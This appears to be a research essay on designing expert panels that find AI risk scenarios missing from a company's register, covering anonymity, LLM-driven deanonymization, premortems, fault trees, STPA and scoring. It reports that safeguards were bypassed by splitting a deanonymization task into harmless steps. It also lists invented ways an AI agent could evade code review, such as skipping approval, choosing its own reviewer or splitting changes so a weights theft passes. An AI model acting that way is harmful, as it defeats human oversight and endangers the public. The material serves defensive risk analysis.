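Most invited experts don't take part, and those who do may not be typical. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), researchers approached 303 experts and got 76 replies. People from non-profits made up 39.5% of respondents against an intended 34.0%, and AI safety experts 38.2% against 35.6%, which is about four and two people more than intended. Industry was under-represented. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had an estimated response rate of 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited through a conference and the researchers' own contacts, and also ended up short of people from industry. The MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), got 163 completed surveys from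 the 826 invitations it could track.

Sceptics sometimes refuse to take part on principle. One conference speaker declined an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The organisers then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Their forecasts were no evidence that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

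Self-selection shifts the average in an opinion survey, but in a search for omissions it deprives the panel of whatever only the absent people know. An engineer who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly may still know which alarms her colleagues have switched off, and she will probably ignore an invitation to "help prevent AI catastrophe". To reduce self-selection, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) limited what its invitations revealed about the survey's content, and 15% of the people contacted took part. Organisers can also set a quota for each group and keep inviting people until they fill it. They can pay participants, which raised the response more than privacy did in the trial with American veterans. Those who still decline might agree to send a single scenario, much as one consultant did in the hospital study.

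### How many experts

Suppose each expert, working alone, names a given scenario with probability p. The chance that none of n experts names it is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. At p = 0.05, 20 experts have a 64% chance of finding the scenario and 45 experts have a 90% chance.

| p | 10 experts | 20 experts | 45 experts | Experts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
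| 0.01 | 10% | 18% | 36% | 230 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 64% | 90% | 45 |
| 0.10 | 65% | 88% | 99% | 22 |

Nobody knows p for a scenario nobody has described yet, so the table is only a planning aid. Its figures are also too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the experts' answers were independent. Experts who trained together and read the same papers tend to think of the same things.

Forecasters have a standard way to adjust for correlation between experts' answers. If any two members of a panel of n experts give answers with a correlation of c, the panel is equivalent to n/[1 + (n−1)c] independent experts. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) applies this formula to groups of voting agents. With c = 0.3, 20 experts are equivalent to about 3 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 1/c, or about 3.3. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*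 (2012) reaches the same limit for probability estimates. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, likewise writes that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones.

The effective number of 3 describes the precision of an average, but a search succeeds if just one person names the scenario, so it would be a mistake to put 3 into the discovery formula and conclude that the chance of finding the scenario is 14%. *The Phases of Hierarchy* also contains a simple model in which all members copy a single view with probability c and otherwise answer independently. Adapted from majority votes to discovery, it gives a chance of cp + (1−c)[1 − (1−p)ⁿ]. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.05, 20 experts find the scenario 46% of the time instead of 64%, and 45 experts find it 65% of the time instead of 90%. At these values, the chance stays below 72% however large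 the panel is.

Experts more often miss the same scenario because they all lack the same piece of knowledge than because they copy one another. Suppose a quarter of the available experts have worked with backup systems that failed together. Each of them has a 20% chance of naming the scenario, and nobody else would think of it, so the average p is still 0.05. A panel of 20 that includes five of these people finds the scenario with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A panel that includes none of them never finds it, even with 200 members.

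A reasonable starting point is therefore 25 to 45 people, with at least five from each of the five groups. To catch withheld concerns, several insiders should work in the same part of the company.

### Keeping names apart from answers

Organisers have to check that panellists are who they say they are, but some panellists will want nobody to know what they wrote. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, offered its 53 respondents anonymity without checking their identities. As a result, the organisers could not tell whether respondents favoured their own research areas, and some respondents may have been uninvited people who got the link from an invited expert.

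| Arrangement | Who could link a name to an answer | Follow-up questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator employed by the company | The facilitator, and perhaps her managers | Easy | The panellist may fear the company itself |
| Independent third party | The outside body | Easy | A leak, a break-in or a court order |
| One-time access codes | Nobody, if two bodies keep their records apart | Through an inbox | The answer itself may identify its author |

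Access codes could work as follows:

1. A verifier, such as a professional society, checks each candidate's job and experience.
2. Each accepted candidate draws a sealed code from a shuffled batch. The verifier knows who has a code but not which one.
3. The candidate enters the code on a website that a different body runs. The code works once and opens an account under a pseudonym.
4. The facilitator uses the pseudonym to match answers across rounds and sends questions to the account's inbox.

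A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same job online by letting the verifier approve a code without seeing it. The inbox is worth the trouble because Aranda and colleagues found that analysts' written reports left out much of what they could recall when asked, and the same is probably true of panellists.

Codes don't remove every link between an answer and its author. To tell which answers came from insiders, the facilitator has to give insiders a separate batch of codes, and a batch of five narrows the author down to five people. An insider who logs in from a company laptop may also leave a trace in her employer's network records.

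For most panels, an independent third party that promises confidentiality is probably enough, with codes available to anyone who wants them. The third party should follow NASA's example and destroy the list linking names to answers when the last round ends.

### How a scenario identifies its author

Suppose the invented company has 3,000 employees, of whom 60 work on security and 4 on code review. A code reviewer on the panel who withholds her name but gives her employer, role and specialism is one of only four possible people. If she adds that she has been on the team for six years, she may be the only match. Even ordinary facts can identify someone when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an estimate that zip code, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

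Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours. Language models that can search the web now do it cheaply. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 of the interviews with scientists and used widely available models to link six to specific published works, and in some cases to one author. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li split the task into steps that each looked harmless.

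Lermen and colleagues took a similar approach further. Their agent suggested names for 11 of 33 scientists from the same interviews, and they judged nine of the names correct. It also identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News after the team had removed direct identifiers from their profiles, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The Hacker News users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were easier to find than people who try to hide.

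Nobody can be certain that the names found for the real interviewees are right. Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *AgentDoxx* by generating 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. The best models identified the person behind about 48% of them. Some models that anyone can download identified 15–28% without searching the web, so an employer could try this on its own computers, where no AI provider would notice.

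These figures don't measure the risk to a typical panellist, because all 822 people had discussed themselves publicly online. When Wen and Li tried to match all 1,250 real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The risk was much higher for scientists who described particular projects, and a useful failure scenario resembles those interviews more than a general chat about work. An employer also has staff lists, project records and years of emails that no outside researcher could search.

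Emails would also help someone recognize a panel member's writing style. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning and could often tell who had written a news article. Rewriting the articles made their writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

An employer's guess may do harm even if it is wrong. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right name had appeared in the search results but a model settled on someone else, it usually named a specific wrong person. In a company, that person could be a colleague who never joined the panel.

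### Editing the answers

As a precaution, the facilitator usually paraphrases answers before anyone else reads them. Wen and Li tested several kinds of editing on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. Before editing, the models were right 75% of the time on average. Automatic masking of names and places reduced this to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 46%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, though some models detected the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors.

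False details in a failure scenario might lead a reader to fix the wrong safeguard. Wen and Li did nearly as well (35%) by training a small model to find the identifying passages and deleting them. A facilitator can do something similar by hand. The combination of role, project and time span is usually what identifies an expert, so she should cut those details and keep the failure mechanism. For example, "In my six years on access control, I've never seen the checker catch this" becomes "The checking model may consistently miss one type of flaw".

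The facilitator should show the edited version to the panellist, who knows best which details would identify her and can object if the edit has changed her meaning. The facilitator could also ask a language model to guess the author, but the model should run on the facilitator's own computer, and certainly not on the servers of the company in question. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can still identify the speaker in a rewritten interview and how much useful content survives, and the facilitator should check both too.

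Sometimes the fact that identifies the author is also the most important one, as with the unread code. The facilitator can leave it out of the version panellists see and have the company's auditor find out from every team who reads the changes a model has approved. Asking every team avoids singling out the one that prompted the question.

### Secrecy duties and dangerous scenarios

The simplest way to free insiders from their duty of confidentiality is a written waiver from the company. It should cover all staff, because waivers for named individuals would reveal who is on the panel. Without a waiver, insiders can still describe general mechanisms that involve no company secrets, but they should get legal advice before writing about particular safeguards. If an organiser promises more protection than the law gives, a panellist who relies on that promise could lose her job.

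Some scenarios, such as a precise account of how to steal a model's weights, are also dangerous because they would help an attacker as much as a defender. The research on re-identification offers some precedents for handling such material. Lermen and colleagues describe their agent only in outline and withhold the prompts. Li told Anthropic about the weakness in its dataset. Wen and Li keep their interviews and the answer key private, and plan to let other researchers run tests through a controlled service.

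A panel could keep three versions of a dangerous scenario. The published register would name the harm and the type of safeguard that fails. Panellists would see enough of the mechanism to score it. Only the person responsible for fixing the problem, and perhaps two or three specialists who check the reasoning, would see the full details. The invitation should ask panellists not to send working instructions for an attack or a weapon through the ordinary questionnaire, since even a secure one can leak.

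The company should not decide alone which scenarios are too dangerous to publish, because it could withhold a merely embarrassing scenario by calling it dangerous. An outside specialist can make the decision, and the organisers can publish the number of scenarios withheld.

### Counting concerns without learning what they are

Some people will not describe a concern under any conditions. Organisers can still estimate how many such people there are with randomised response, a technique Warner proposed in 1965. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) reports that researchers have seldom applied it since.

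Suppose 60 employees each roll a die in private and then answer "Do you know of a safeguard that doesn't work as documented?" Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes and anyone who rolls a 6 says no, whatever the truth. The rest answer truthfully. If 18 people (30%) say yes, about 10 of them said so because they rolled a 1. About 10 others had to say no because they rolled a 6, which leaves about 8 yeses among 40 truthful answers, or 20%. If π is the true rate, the share who say yes is 1/6 + (2/3)π, so π = (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 0.20.

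Randomised response makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 60) ÷ (2/3), or about 0.089, so the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 37%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly and 20% said yes, the interval would be about 10% to 30%. Randomised response needs roughly three times as many people to match that precision.

It doesn't give complete protection either. In this example, 56% of the people who say yes really have a concern, compared with 20% of all employees. A manager who saw the individual answers would learn something, though not enough to be sure about anyone.

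The method also depends on people answering as the die directs, and an innocent person may dislike giving an incriminating answer. *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, from the American Political Science Association, describes a field test that cast doubt on forced answers but found clear benefits from letting people fill in their answers privately.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues had the survey system add the noise instead. They telephoned 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer and asked about harassment by supervisors. For some workers, the system recorded every yes as a yes but changed a random share of the noes to yeses, so a worker could always blame the system for a complaint. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023) gives the rate of physical harassment,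 after statistical correction, as 5.7%, compared with 1.5% among workers who answered direct questions. For sexual harassment the rates were 7.7% and 1.8%. Leaving out the question about the supervisor's name made little difference by itself. Few teams had a second worker who reported the same type of harassment, so an organiser who ignores a concern until somebody else confirms it may miss a real problem.

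In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. Half see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus one stating a sensitive concern. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of people have that concern. Zhou (2019) cites a study of vote buying in Nicaragua in which 2.4% admitted it when asked directly, while the estimate from indirect methods was 24.3%. But list experiments need large samples. With 30 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 50 percentage points either way.

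Neither method produces a scenario for the register. They are more useful for checking whether the other arrangements work, and organisers should ask the whole workforce, not only the panel. With 600 employees, the margin of error for the die method falls to between 5 and 6 points. An estimate of 20% would mean that about 120 people know of a safeguard that doesn't work as documented. If the anonymous channel had received only two reports by then, the organisers would have good reason to doubt that staff trust it.

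## Generating scenarios that are not on the register

In the first round, the facilitator asks each panellist to write down failure scenarios. She has to decide whether panellists may talk beforehand, whether they see the register, and how to word the question. Experiments give fairly clear guidance on talking and some on showing the register. Engineers and project managers have developed several techniques for wording the question, but there is little evidence of how many new scenarios each one produces.

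### Writing alone first

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by having some people brainstorm in groups and the same number work alone, then comparing how many different ideas each set of people produced in total. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

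Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the reason. Group members might leave the work to others, or fear what the others will think. They also have to wait for a turn to speak, which Diehl and Stroebe call production blocking. To test the effect of waiting, they gave 60 psychology students, in groups of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some students sat together and others in separate rooms. In some of the separate rooms, lights showed when another member was talking, and the student had to stay silent until the lights went off.

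| Arrangement | Different ideas per four students |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing nobody | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, with lights that students could ignore | 102.7 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106.0 |

Waiting to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when students could not hear one another. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so students had time for more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they don't develop new ones while they wait. Each arrangement had only three sets of four students, but the difference is large and fits the earlier experiments.

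People who brainstorm in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* describes three decades of research that began by asking why groups did so much worse. Psychologists have disagreed much less about whether this loss exists than about how much of it comes from waiting to speak and how much from having an audience. Panellists should write alone on either explanation, because doing so removes both the wait and the audience. The case is stronger for a large panel, because the gap widened with group size when other researchers compared groups of five, seven and nine.

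Working alone also produced more good ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, with 48 schoolboys, average quality was about the same whether the boys worked alone or together. But when the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, four boys working separately produced 13.3 good ideas and four working together produced 3.0.

The facilitator could also tell panellists that she will read each person's list separately and that nobody will grade it. In the experiments, students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic under ordinary conditions, but about 26 when they believed that judges or fellow students would evaluate them. The schoolboys, however, produced more when they expected individual assessment than when they expected the researchers to pool their ideas, perhaps because some left the work to others when their own share would not show. Diehl and Stroebe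 argue that this temptation is weak in brainstorming because suggesting an idea takes little effort. Writing out a failure scenario takes much more, so the temptation may be stronger on a risk panel.

### When to show the register

Panellists who have read the register won't waste time describing what is already in it, but reading a list can make it harder to think of anything else. In experiments on part-list cueing, people learn a list of words and then try to recall it, some with a few of the words shown as hints. Those given hints recall fewer of the remaining words. *Deceitful hints*, a meta-analysis of 109 samples with 5,605 participants, found that this effect is robust and of medium size. The effect did not vary significantly with the number of hints or the time allowed, so showing panellists a shorter list or giving them more time may not help much.

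Remembering a list of words is very different from imagining how an AI system might fail. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* cites slightly closer evidence, from experiments in which hints also impaired recall from general knowledge. But those participants were still retrieving things they knew, whereas a panellist has to combine facts in a new way. The fault-tree experiment with the car mechanics is probably the more relevant warning, and it also supports starting panellists with a blank page.

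People recall more words from a list sorted into categories when they see the category names. Showing experts the register's headings may therefore be safer than showing them its entries, though the headings won't help them think of scenarios in a category that the register lacks.

The facilitator does not have to choose one or the other. She can ask unaided, then show the list and ask again:

1. Each panellist gets a short description of the company's systems and writes scenarios on a blank page.
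2. The panellist works through one structured prompt and adds to the list.
3. The facilitator saves these answers, so that nobody later deletes a scenario because it looks like something on the register.
4. The panellist reads the register, says which entry comes closest to each scenario, and adds anything the entries bring to mind.

The closest evidence for this order comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. Project teams there first wrote down risks without a list, then later reviewed each part of the project using guide lists and set topics. According to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by the Energy Facility Contractors Group, 313 of the 425 risks that reached the registers (74%) came from the unaided sessions and the other 112 from the later reviews. The two sets contained similar proportions of serious and minor risks. Stopping after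 the first session would have missed about a quarter of the registered risks, though the prompts may not explain all of the extra 112, because the teams knew more about their projects by then.

### Premortems

The unaided sessions at Savannah River were premortems, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein developed. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. The members then take turns reading out one reason each.

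In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention. The technique brought out two pieces of information that people had withheld, though Klein chose the case to recommend his own method.

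A panel whose members never meet could do it like this:

1. The facilitator describes the system and its main safeguards.
2. She states the failure as a fact: "It is December 2028. The company has had the worst accident in its history, and the cause was not on its register."
3. Each panellist spends about 20 minutes writing down what might have happened.
4. The facilitator asks for one more cause, which the panellist would hesitate to raise in a meeting.
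5. Each panellist picks the most useful answers and writes them out as chains of events.

Klein calls the underlying idea prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and explaining it. He writes that 1989 research found it improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this is wrong. The researchers, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined an event as certain, but they did not assess whether the reasons were any good. EFCOG repeats a version of the claim, saying that the ability to identify risks increases by up to 30%.

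Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. Senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They also found more of the rare, serious events that planners had missed in the real case on which the exercise was based, a task very close to that of a risk panel. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests. But unlike brainstorming, a premortem normally starts with silent writing, so part of its advantage may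 come from working alone. A panel whose members already write separately might therefore gain less.

Most other experiments measured confidence. Collins reports that Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, and that a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared individual and group premortems among 43 students and found no significant difference in confidence, which is mildly reassuring for a panel whose members work separately. But lower confidence in a plan doesn't show that a premortem produced new scenarios, and experiments comparing it with simply asking for the worst case have had mixed results on whether it produces more reasons.

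Premortems produce long lists. The 39 sessions at Savannah River yielded 1,232 risks, with 11 to 60 per session. Each session took about three hours, including time to plan responses. EFCOG concludes that the technique is far more efficient than others, but gives no comparable figures for them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure from ten teams. One common reason was that the game was too complex, but few teams simplified their designs afterwards.

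Premortems may also lead people to overlook their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck. An engineer on a risk panel might write about clever attackers and leave out her own team's habits. The facilitator could ask every insider for at least one failure that their own team could have prevented, though nobody seems to have tested whether this corrects the bias.

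### Working backward from a harm

A premortem leaves the panellist free to decide what went wrong. A fault tree starts with a particular harm and traces it back to its causes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe how analysts join the branches with AND, where several things must all happen, and OR, where any one is enough. A panellist could apply this to the theft of model weights:

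1. Write down the harm: an intruder copies the weights.
2. Ask what must have happened just before. The intruder reached the storage AND nobody stopped the transfer.
3. Ask how each of those could happen. The intruder reached the storage with a stolen password OR through a flaw in the access-control program.
4. Continue until each branch ends in something the company can check. The flaw went live because one model wrote it AND the other passed it AND no engineer read it.
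5. List the smallest combinations of failures that would be enough to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets.

One combination is the writing model's mistake, the checking model's mistake, the unread code and the unnoticed transfer. A company that records failures one component at a time could have all four on its register and still not see that together they amount to a theft.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar tree for an AI-assisted disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They also describe the bow-tie diagram, which puts an event such as losing control of an AI agent in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The right-hand side prompts a panel to ask what happens if the emergency plan fails too. Touzet and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't count how many new scenarios the techniques produce. They say that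 published AI scenarios tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattack, and seldom follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

Working backward is good for finding missing pathways but not missing categories, because the panellist needs a harm to start from. It also works poorly when causes reinforce one another. If two companies keep shortening their safety tests because each sees the other doing so, the panellist cannot trace the problem to a first cause. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Koessler and Schuett recommend a related technique, the fishbone diagram, for highly uncertain AI risks but warn against using it for competitive dynamics.

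As with the register, panellists should draw their own trees before they see anyone else's.

### Combining register entries

Once panellists have seen the register, the facilitator can use its entries as raw material. She gives each panellist a few pairs and asks:

- Could one event cause the other?
- Could one defeat the safeguard against the other, or hide its warning signs?
- Could both happen at once for the same reason?

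The answer to the second question would be yes for the pair of entries in which the checking model and the engineers each rely on the other.

The facilitator can divide the pairs that the auditor picked out among the panel. If there are 60 pairs and she wants two people to consider each, everyone on a panel of 30 gets four. There are far more combinations of three (19,600 for a register of 50 entries), and fault trees are a better way to find those. Nobody appears to have published a measure of how many useful scenarios pairing produces. Pairing can only combine dangers already recorded, but it takes little extra work once the audit is complete.

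### Unsafe control actions

Some accidents happen although every component works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation and other industries, looks for these accidents in the commands that people and machines give one another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
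2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could bring about each unsafe command.

The third stage consists of four questions. Suppose an engineer on call can withdraw a faulty model update:

| Question | Possible answer |
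|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The update stays live while it gives customers dangerous advice |
| What if giving it causes harm? | The engineer restores an older version with a known security flaw |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | She withdraws the update after customers have acted on the advice |
| What if it lasts too long or not long enough? | The system reinstalls the update overnight |

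In the fourth stage, the panellist might find that the engineer did nothing because customer complaints reach her only in a weekly summary. The complaints system worked as intended, and the engineer did what the company had asked of her.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, but the evidence is a demonstration on one published AI scenario, and no second team analysed that scenario with an unstructured method for comparison. Mylius also cites a pilot outside AI, at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

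Panellists cannot give five months, even part-time, so the facilitator would have to draw the diagram herself and assign each person a few commands. Her diagram would then limit what they find, as happened in the warfarin study. She should ask them what is missing from the diagram before they start on the commands.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI, but the results can be hard to use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This requirement is sensible and suggests a failure scenario in which the model is more capable than its tests indicated. But a company can verify that it meets the requirement only if it knows what the model can do, which its tests may not show.

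### Guidewords

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what each part of a system is meant to do. The analyst applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to that purpose to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow. SWIFT, the what-if method from the warfarin study, uses looser prompts, such as timing or amount.

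HAZOP and SWIFT suit an AI company's procedures better than its models. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems are hard to apply to frontier AI. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a panellist who applies "more" to "the model answers questions" will soon wonder what "more" refers to. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 adaptation by Wisakanto and others that organises the search around aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and what its surroundings allow it to do. This gives panellists specific aspects to examine, although somebody still has to choose them.

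The guidewords work well on a procedure such as "a person approves code changes made by an AI agent":

| Guideword | What might happen |
|---|---|
| No | The agent uses an emergency route that skips approval |
| More | The agent submits 400 changes a day, and the reviewer has seconds for each |
| Less | The reviewer reads the agent's summary and not the code |
| As well as | Approving one change also gives the agent lasting access to the system |
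| Part of | Each reviewer sees only one piece of a larger change |
| Reverse | The agent chooses which person will review its work |
| Other than | A second agent approves the change through a person's account |
| Early | The agent edits the code after the person has approved it |
| Late | The change goes live before the person looks at it |

Some of these deviations are dull, and an auditor may already have listed them. A good panellist moves through the list quickly and stops at those for which she cannot name a safeguard.

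No panellist has time for every technique. The premortem is the best one for everybody, because it needs little explanation and at least one relevant experiment supports it. The facilitator can assign the other techniques according to what each panellist knows. Insiders could apply guidewords to procedures they use, safety engineers from other industries could take the STPA questions, and people who might be harmed could work backward from the harms they fear most.

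### Writing out a scenario

A deviation is only the start of a scenario. Touzet and colleagues say that a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards may succeed or fail, and the final harm. A panel looking for omissions should also ask for an early sign that the company can watch for, and for the nearest register entry, so that others can judge whether the scenario is new.

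Here is how a panellist might complete such a form for "part of", the case where each reviewer sees only one piece of a larger change.

| Field | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The company makes its AI agent submit small changes, so that people can read them, and sends each one to whichever engineer is free |
| Cause | To speed up nightly backups, the agent submits three changes. The first lets the backup tool copy the model weights, the second moves backups to a server outside the secure network, and the third turns off encryption |
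| Failed safeguard | Three engineers each read one change and approve it, assuming that the other protections are still in place |
| Harm | An intruder finds the server and copies the weights, and a hostile group runs the model without safeguards |
| Early sign | A single task given to the agent leads to several approved changes with no reviewer in common |
| Nearest register entry | Number 14, in which the writing and checking models share a blind spot |

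The agent in this scenario is not malicious, and none of the engineers is careless. The review fails partly because of the rule about small changes, which exists to make review easier. The company's planned response to entry 14 is to have engineers read every change to access control. This would not prevent the theft, because the engineers did read the change and it looked reasonable by itself. It would be better to have one person review everything the agent does for a given task.

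Panellists often cannot fill in every field. The facilitator should accept incomplete forms, because one person may know about the backups and another about how the company assigns reviewers. She can ask other panellists to fill the gaps, or ask the form's author about them later.

### Merging the answers

If 30 panellists send five scenarios each, the facilitator has 150 answers, and many will overlap. A practical rule is to merge two answers only if the same response would stop both at the same point in the chain. By this rule, "Both models overlook the same rare bug in the login code" and "the checker can't see flaws that the writer can't see" are one scenario. The backup scenario and the shared blind spot both involve AI-written code passing review and a thief getting the weights, but they stay separate because a company that fixed one would still be exposed to the other.

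Sometimes one answer, such as "AI-written code could expose the weights", is a general version of another. The facilitator should keep the general answer as a heading and list the specific ones under it, because merging them would lose the detail that shows the company what to fix.

Diehl and Stroebe's experiments are a useful model for the checking. One assistant wrote each idea on a separate card. A second removed the duplicates without knowing whether a set of cards came from a talking group or from people working alone, and a third repeated this work on a sample. In the first experiment, the two who checked for duplicates agreed on 99.64% of all possible pairs of ideas. That figure overstates how reliable their judgments were, because nearly all pairs are obviously different. A set of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs, so the same rate would leave about 18 disputed pairs, which is a lot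 if the set has only 20 or 30 real duplicates. A facilitator who reports agreement should count only the pairs that at least one person wanted to merge.

For a risk panel, the procedure could be:

1. The facilitator puts each scenario on a separate card, without the author's name, employer or group.
2. She and a specialist in the subject sort the cards independently.
3. They merge two scenarios only if both of them chose to, and otherwise keep both.
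4. She sends the merged text to each author and asks whether their scenario is still in it.
5. They compare the remaining scenarios with the register, using the same rule.
6. She records how many panellists named each scenario and keeps the original answers in a secure place, so that she can undo a merge.

The specialist is included because two failures can look alike to anyone who doesn't know the mechanism. The check by the panellists who wrote the scenarios matters just as much, since only they know what they meant. A panellist with an anonymous account can reply through that account's inbox.

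When the facilitator is unsure whether two scenarios are the same, she should keep both. If they are the same, panellists waste a few minutes scoring both, and the count of separate scenarios comes out somewhat too high. But if she merges two different scenarios, one of them is lost before anybody has scored it.

When a facilitator groups the panel's answers, the new scenarios the panel exists to find are the most likely to be lost. A new scenario often comes from one person, in unfamiliar terms, and the facilitator may file it under the familiar heading it most resembles. A facilitator who reduced 150 answers to a dozen headings such as "theft of model weights" would find all twelve already on the register and wrongly report that the panel had found nothing new.

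## Feedback between rounds and scoring the scenarios

After merging the answers, the facilitator might have 60 scenarios that the register lacks, more than a company can investigate at once. The panel scores them in rounds to help the company decide what to fix first.

### What the panellists score

Four scales cover most of what the company needs to know:

| Scale | Question | One end | Other end |
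|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is this in the next year, with today's safeguards? | Below 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 10 |
| Severity | What is the worst realistic outcome? | Staff lose a day's work | More than 50 people die |
| Novelty | Would the planned response to an existing entry stop it? | Yes | No |
| Ease of detection | When would the company notice? | Within an hour, from an existing alarm | After the harm |

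Every point on a scale needs a written description, or anchor. Without anchors, a severity of 4 out of 5 might mean a week of disruption to a security engineer and a hundred deaths to a biologist, and the average of their scores would be meaningless. Definitions can change answers a great deal. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question specified that this included letting radicals hold meetings.

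Questions about likelihood also need a stated period. A danger with a 2% chance each year has an 18% chance over ten years, so without a stated period, two panellists who agree completely could answer 2% and 18%.

Rowe and Wright recommend asking for frequencies where possible, since people reason better about "how many out of 1,000" than about the chance of a single event. They cite a study in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as a third of new businesses survive. The facilitator could ask how many of 1,000 companies with the same safeguards would suffer the failure within a year. But Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that nobody has a record of past frequencies for a rare event. The 1,000 companies are imaginary, so the question may improve how panellists think but gives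 them no new data.

Panellists may also overestimate the chance of a detailed scenario. Goodwin and Wright warn that people estimating the chance of several events all happening tend to stay too close to the chance of one of them. If a failure needs four steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. The facilitator can ask a panellist for the chance of each step given the earlier ones, multiply the answers, and show her any difference from her overall estimate. Researchers disagree about whether breaking a question up like this makes answers more accurate, but it does show which step a panellist doubts.

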